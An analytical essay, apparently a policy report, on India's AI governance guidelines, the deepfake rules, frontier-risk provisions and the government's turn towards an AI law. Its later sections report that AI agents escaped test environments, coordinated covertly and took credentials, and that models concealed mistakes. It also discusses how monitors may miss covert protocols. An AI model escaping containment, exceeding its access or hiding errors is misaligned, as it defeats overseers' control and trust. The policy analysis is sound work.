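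The government appointed none of the regulators that the committee had suggested as members of the governance group. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that the group will still coordinate policy across sectoral regulators. Its tasks include sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Putting automated welfare checks under "defer" would address some of IFF's concerns, but it is unclear whether a ministry or a state government would have to comply.

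CIS's warning about industry influence looks justified. Nasscom is one of the industry bodies on the TPEC, and Tech Observer lists no civil society group among the members. The committee only advises, but its advice covers risks and gaps in regulation, where industry and the public may well want different things.

The accountability tools have made less visible progress. The national incident database does not appear to have opened, though the committee had planned it only for the medium term. In September 2026, ministry sources said that an obligation to report AI safety incidents already exists, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They may have meant the cybersecurity rules, which would not cover harms such as a wrongly cancelled ration card. It is also unclear whether MeitY drew up the compliance schedule.

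On 31 October 2026 MeitY launched a handbook on using one techno-legal tool, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, to train AI models (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). The tool is a system for sharing data with recorded consent. The drafting committee had itself warned that the system has a limited role once a model is trained. It could protect the widow's data during training, but it couldn't correct a false match afterwards.

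Binding duties in a general AI law are further off. On 8 October the IT minister promised a consultation paper within a month, but *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 6 December that it was late.

### The deepfake rules of February 2026

India adopted binding AI rules in this period, and IFF opposed them. Platforms must now label AI-generated media and remove any that is unlawful. In a statement carried in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), IFF said that AI needs regulation but that these rules expand censorship.

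The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) objected mainly to the shorter deadlines. Platforms must obey a government takedown order within three hours, down from 36, and an order from the government's appeals committee within two hours, down from 24. IFF argued that nobody can review content properly in that time, so platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe. It added that the person who posted the content often gets no notice or hearing.

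IFF also objected to a requirement that platforms reveal a user's identity, without a court order, to a complainant who claims to be a victim. It thought a ban on synthetic media that falsely depicts people or events "in a manner that is likely to deceive" could cover satire.

In a report published the same month, IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate acknowledged some improvement. According to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026), they noted that the government had narrowed the definition of synthetic media and exempted educational and research content, though not journalism, art or satire. They warned that the permanent metadata the rules require could expose a whistleblower who uses AI to redact a document.

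In the same report, the two groups called for binding rules that would restrict the government's own powers. They wanted it to prohibit predictive policing and the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, and to put the AI that state authorities buy under independent oversight. The deepfake rules, by contrast, mostly restrict platforms and their users.

Other groups also distinguished between labelling and censorship. IT for Change had asked for a disclosure duty in its comments on the draft. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, shared IFF's concerns about the rules but wanted a dedicated transparency framework covering every stage of making AI content, with less emphasis on taking it down.

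Critics who push for a binding AI law risk getting one they object to. Such a law could set strict duties for companies but also give ministries more power over online speech, without restricting police use of facial recognition. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) would probably oppose that law even though it would be binding.

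## Frontier AI risks and the government's move towards a law

Most critics of the Guidelines wrote about AI that companies and officials already use, such as software that screens job applicants or matches welfare records. The drafting committee also considered loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This worry applies mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the agents that developers build on them.

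### Loss of control in the text

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list six categories of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. The committee wrote that loss of control "could disrupt public order and safety", but its ten-point summary of India's approach lists only the other five categories. This is probably a drafting slip, though an official who read just the summary wouldn't know that the committee had considered the risk.

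The committee was more specific about AI agents, warning that advanced systems "may create covert protocols" or work together in ways that worsen security problems, spread disinformation and cause loss of control. It used unusually firm wording in saying that governance frameworks "must therefore" include monitoring standards, audit trails and human checks at critical decision points.

Where people have time to review an AI system's output, the committee wanted them to be able to override it before it causes harm. In high-speed trading nobody can react in time, so the committee suggested automated checks, built-in constraints and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. It also recommended regular testing, monitoring and reporting protocols, especially in critical sectors.

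These controls suit a system with a known purpose. A trading firm knows what normal trading looks like and can set a limit accordingly. Setting a limit for a general-purpose agent is much harder, because its normal behaviour depends on the task a user has given it. The committee also didn't explain how a monitor would recognise a covert protocol, which could look like ordinary traffic in the logs.

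An endnote cites a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, on preparing for loss-of-control emergencies. The committee's proposals are mostly about prevention. They don't name an official who could order a shutdown or set out a procedure for warning other operators that a system is out of control.

### Who would have to act

The Guidelines and their annexes don't set a capability threshold, which some AI rules use to give developers extra duties once a model exceeds a set level of measured ability or training computation. They also don't require anyone to test a model before release, and they place no specific duties on frontier developers.

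A few passages in the guidelines come close to addressing frontier AI risks. The committee recommended obligations for developers, deployers and users in proportion to their function and the risk of harm, but its examples are measures such as transparency reports, content removal and complaints procedures. Only firms that want legal immunity in a regulatory sandbox would have to publish what they tested, the guardrails they used and the risks they saw. An annex mentions the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as an example of a voluntary commitment.

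The committee knew that other governments were considering stricter rules for models, and its annex on foreign approaches notes that Australia had proposed mandatory guardrails for general-purpose AI. The draft report of January 2025 had also come closer to setting a threshold by proposing voluntary commitments for highly capable systems.

The committee named loss of control as a risk, along with some remedies, but did not say who must apply them. Its firmest recommendation is to "require human oversight and other safeguards", especially in critical infrastructure. It doesn't say which authority should impose the requirement or whether it should apply to the developer, the deployer or both. The annex that matches seven harms to existing laws does not include loss of control.

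Suppose an Indian bank uses an agent built on a foreign company's model to reconcile accounts, and the agent finds a password and uses it to enter another bank's system. If the first bank had followed the Guidelines, it would have kept logs and put an employee in charge of critical decisions. The Reserve Bank might be able to act against the first bank under its existing powers. But nobody would have been required to check beforehand whether the model tended to do this, and the AISI, which has no enforcement powers, could not have made the developer hand over its test results.

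Existing cybersecurity rules fill part of this gap. Besides the six-hour reporting rule, CERT-In's directions require organisations to keep logs for 180 days and enable audits. Rules from 2014 require safeguards, monitoring and incident response for critical information infrastructure. These duties are binding and would help investigators work out what the bank's agent did. But they cover the security of computer systems and don't set a standard for how a model must behave before a company sells it.

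The committee's advice to put real and present harm first still allows early action, because it also covers threats to life, livelihood or well-being. An electricity regulator could reasonably decide that an agent with access to the grid is such a threat, even if no agent has yet caused a blackout.

The method for assessing risk is a bigger problem. The committee wanted an India-specific framework "based on empirical evidence of harm", and much of that evidence would come from the incident database. This could work well for harms that are common enough to measure, such as biased hiring or wrongly cancelled benefits, but it works badly for rare and severe events. The database might contain no record of such an event until after a disaster that the framework should have prevented.

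Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence, but the Guidelines are inconsistent about whether they count as AI incidents. The main text uses the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. The glossary also includes malfunctions and unpredictable behaviour "potentially causing harm". An agent that left its test environment but did no damage would count only under the glossary's definition, so that definition better suits a database meant to give early warning.

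Indian and foreign AI safety researchers and policy institutes seem to have published very little about these passages. Digital rights groups focused on surveillance, welfare and free expression, while lawyers focused on liability and compliance. Two company executives made the most detailed public arguments about whether India should regulate frontier models.

### The dispute of September 2026

By September 2026 the committee's warning about agents looked accurate. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken out of their test environment, worked together through an external message board and then accessed credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That month OpenAI also disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour. Its models had concealed mistakes, acquired credentials without authorisation and communicated between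 environments that were supposed to be isolated.

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that frontier AI needs binding oversight. He wanted an independent regulator "with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. He thought the industry standards body that frontier developers were promoting could produce useful benchmarks but could not hold its own members to account. He said lower-risk uses could stay under voluntary standards.

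Padmanabhuni also argued that India should test foreign models under Indian conditions, including the country's languages, regional accents, castes and religions. A developer in California might never find out that its model works badly for speakers of a particular dialect. This is a good reason for local testing, but it mostly concerns bias and reliability rather than dangers such as an agent stealing credentials, which don't depend on the user's accent.

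Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder and chief executive of TalentiFi-X, called India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He argued that a blanket AI law could therefore burden start-ups and global capability centres (the Indian offices where multinationals run technology and support work) without reaching the companies that train the models. He preferred voluntary rules for models and binding rules for deployment, particularly in hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

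He said his answer would change if an Indian lab trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system deployed in India caused systemic harm. The first condition requires a definition of frontier scale, which the Guidelines lack. The second is a weak safety rule because it is met only after the harm has happened.

| | Guidelines | Padmanabhuni | Mangalwedhe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Voluntary measures | Binding requirements | Voluntary until one of his two conditions occurs |
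| High-risk uses | Voluntary safeguards, which regulators may later make binding | Binding requirements | Binding requirements |
| Independent testing | By the AISI, with no enforcement powers | By order of a regulator | An immediate priority |

Both men have business interests in the outcome. Padmanabhuni describes himself as a specialist in AI governance, safety and testing, and mandatory tests would probably create more work for people like him. Mangalwedhe's interest is less clear. If his company builds on foreign models, light rules for models would help limit its costs, but his own proposal could subject it to rules as a deployer. Both wanted stricter rules for high-risk uses than the committee had recommended, but they disagreed about whether India should also regulate the models.

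The best argument for starting with deployers is that India can regulate them directly. Regulators can inspect an Indian bank, and the bank can control which accounts an AI agent may enter and how much money it may move. This approach also works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published the weights, a regulator can do little by delaying the release.

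But a deployer usually can't inspect how a model was trained or know what happened in the developer's own tests, and a small hospital is unlikely to have staff who could judge the results. If every Indian deployer has to test the same model, they will repeat a lot of work that the developer could do once.

Neither proposal would have prevented the incidents that started the argument. The agents escaped from test environments, so a rule for Indian deployers would not have applied, and a power to delay release would have come too late. Preventing such escapes requires rules on how developers contain their models during testing, which the countries where the developers work can best enforce. India could still refuse a model access to its market until the developer disclosed any escapes and showed what it had fixed. That would be closer to Padmanabhuni's proposal than to Mangalwedhe's.

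The claim that India is mainly a deployer may also become less true, because the government is funding Indian foundation models. When the committee wrote, four start-ups were receiving this support, which covered up to 25% of their computing costs, with 40% of it in grants and 60% in equity. The government could make safety tests a condition of this money without passing a law. But it would also own part of the companies it was testing, which strengthens the case for an independent regulator.

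### From "not needed" to a promised law

The government kept to the committee's position for several months. On 19 December 2025 it told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The first sign of change came in June 2026, when the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the news agency PTI that India's information technology law predated the rapid rise of AI and that a new legal framework might be necessary. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quoted the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, as saying on 3 July that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He said that existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about deepfakes, but that an additional law might be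 needed. He also said the ministry could prepare a draft, but he would not predict when a law might appear.

Later that month Krishnan told NDTV Profit that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that he still wanted rules that would not stifle innovation. The American example matters in India because supporters of the Guidelines had presented them as a middle course between Europe and the United States, and a middle course would mean stricter rules if the United States moves towards regulation.

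On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month and said it would form the basis for regulation. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quoted him as saying he would "request the department to come out with" the paper. This suggests that officials may not have started writing it, in which case a month was very optimistic.

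Vaishnaw called safety the most important point and deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". He also discussed skills, inclusion and, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*, psychological risks. He said industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. The government was planning to subsidise AI as well as regulate it. Aryan (2026) reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* that he promised in the same speech to guarantee the use of AI chips for up to five years.

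Two weeks later, at the NDTV World Summit on 23 October, he spoke more definitely about a law. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported him saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation. He gave a vaguer date for the paper, which he said would come in the "coming weeks". He also urged the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. EconoTimes reported that he did not propose specific duties for companies or explain what had changed his mind.

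The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026) linked Vaishnaw's remarks to worldwide concern about models that evade their controls and act in secret. The timing fits, and Vaishnaw did say that AI must always remain under human control. But the newspaper made the link itself, and his ministry had started talking about a law months before the September disclosures. Cyberattacks, deepfakes and the American change of policy are also plausible reasons for the move towards a law.

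The month ended on 8 November without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper noted that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption.

### Whether the critics were right

Critics who wanted a dedicated law, such as Pawan Duggal, can fairly say that the government moved towards their view within a year. The committee's defenders can reply that it always expected new laws in the long term. But the committee did not say what would trigger them, so almost any later decision would have been consistent with its advice.

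The government also didn't follow the order of the committee's action plan, which put the incident database before new laws so that the government could use evidence to decide which laws India needs. Vaishnaw announced that the risks had crossed a threshold before there was any public sign that the national database had opened. He may well be right about the risks, but nobody has defined the threshold, so companies and critics can't check his judgement against it.

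Vaishnaw's priorities only partly match what the critics wanted. IFF wanted limits on how the police and welfare departments use AI, but his reported remarks do not mention any. People worried about frontier models may not get what they want either, because he described the paper's focus as "safety related to AI use", which could produce strict duties for social media platforms and none for the companies that train models.

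Vaishnaw also said that legislation alone can't govern AI and called for a techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into the technology. For AI agents, this could mean software that limits what they can access and records what they do. But technical controls can fail, as test environments did when agents escaped them in 2026, so somebody outside the company still has to test the software and have the power to act if it fails.

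MeitY's explanation for the delay gives supporters of flexible rules a reasonable argument. If AI develops too fast for the ministry to finish a consultation paper, it could easily outpace a detailed statute. Parliament could put the lasting duties in the law, such as testing before release and reporting escapes, and let a regulator update the technical threshold. The ministry used a similar power to write the deepfake rules in four months. But the power to update the threshold would also let officials weaken it without a vote in Parliament, which is close to Pattanaik's complaint about most of India's existing AI rules.
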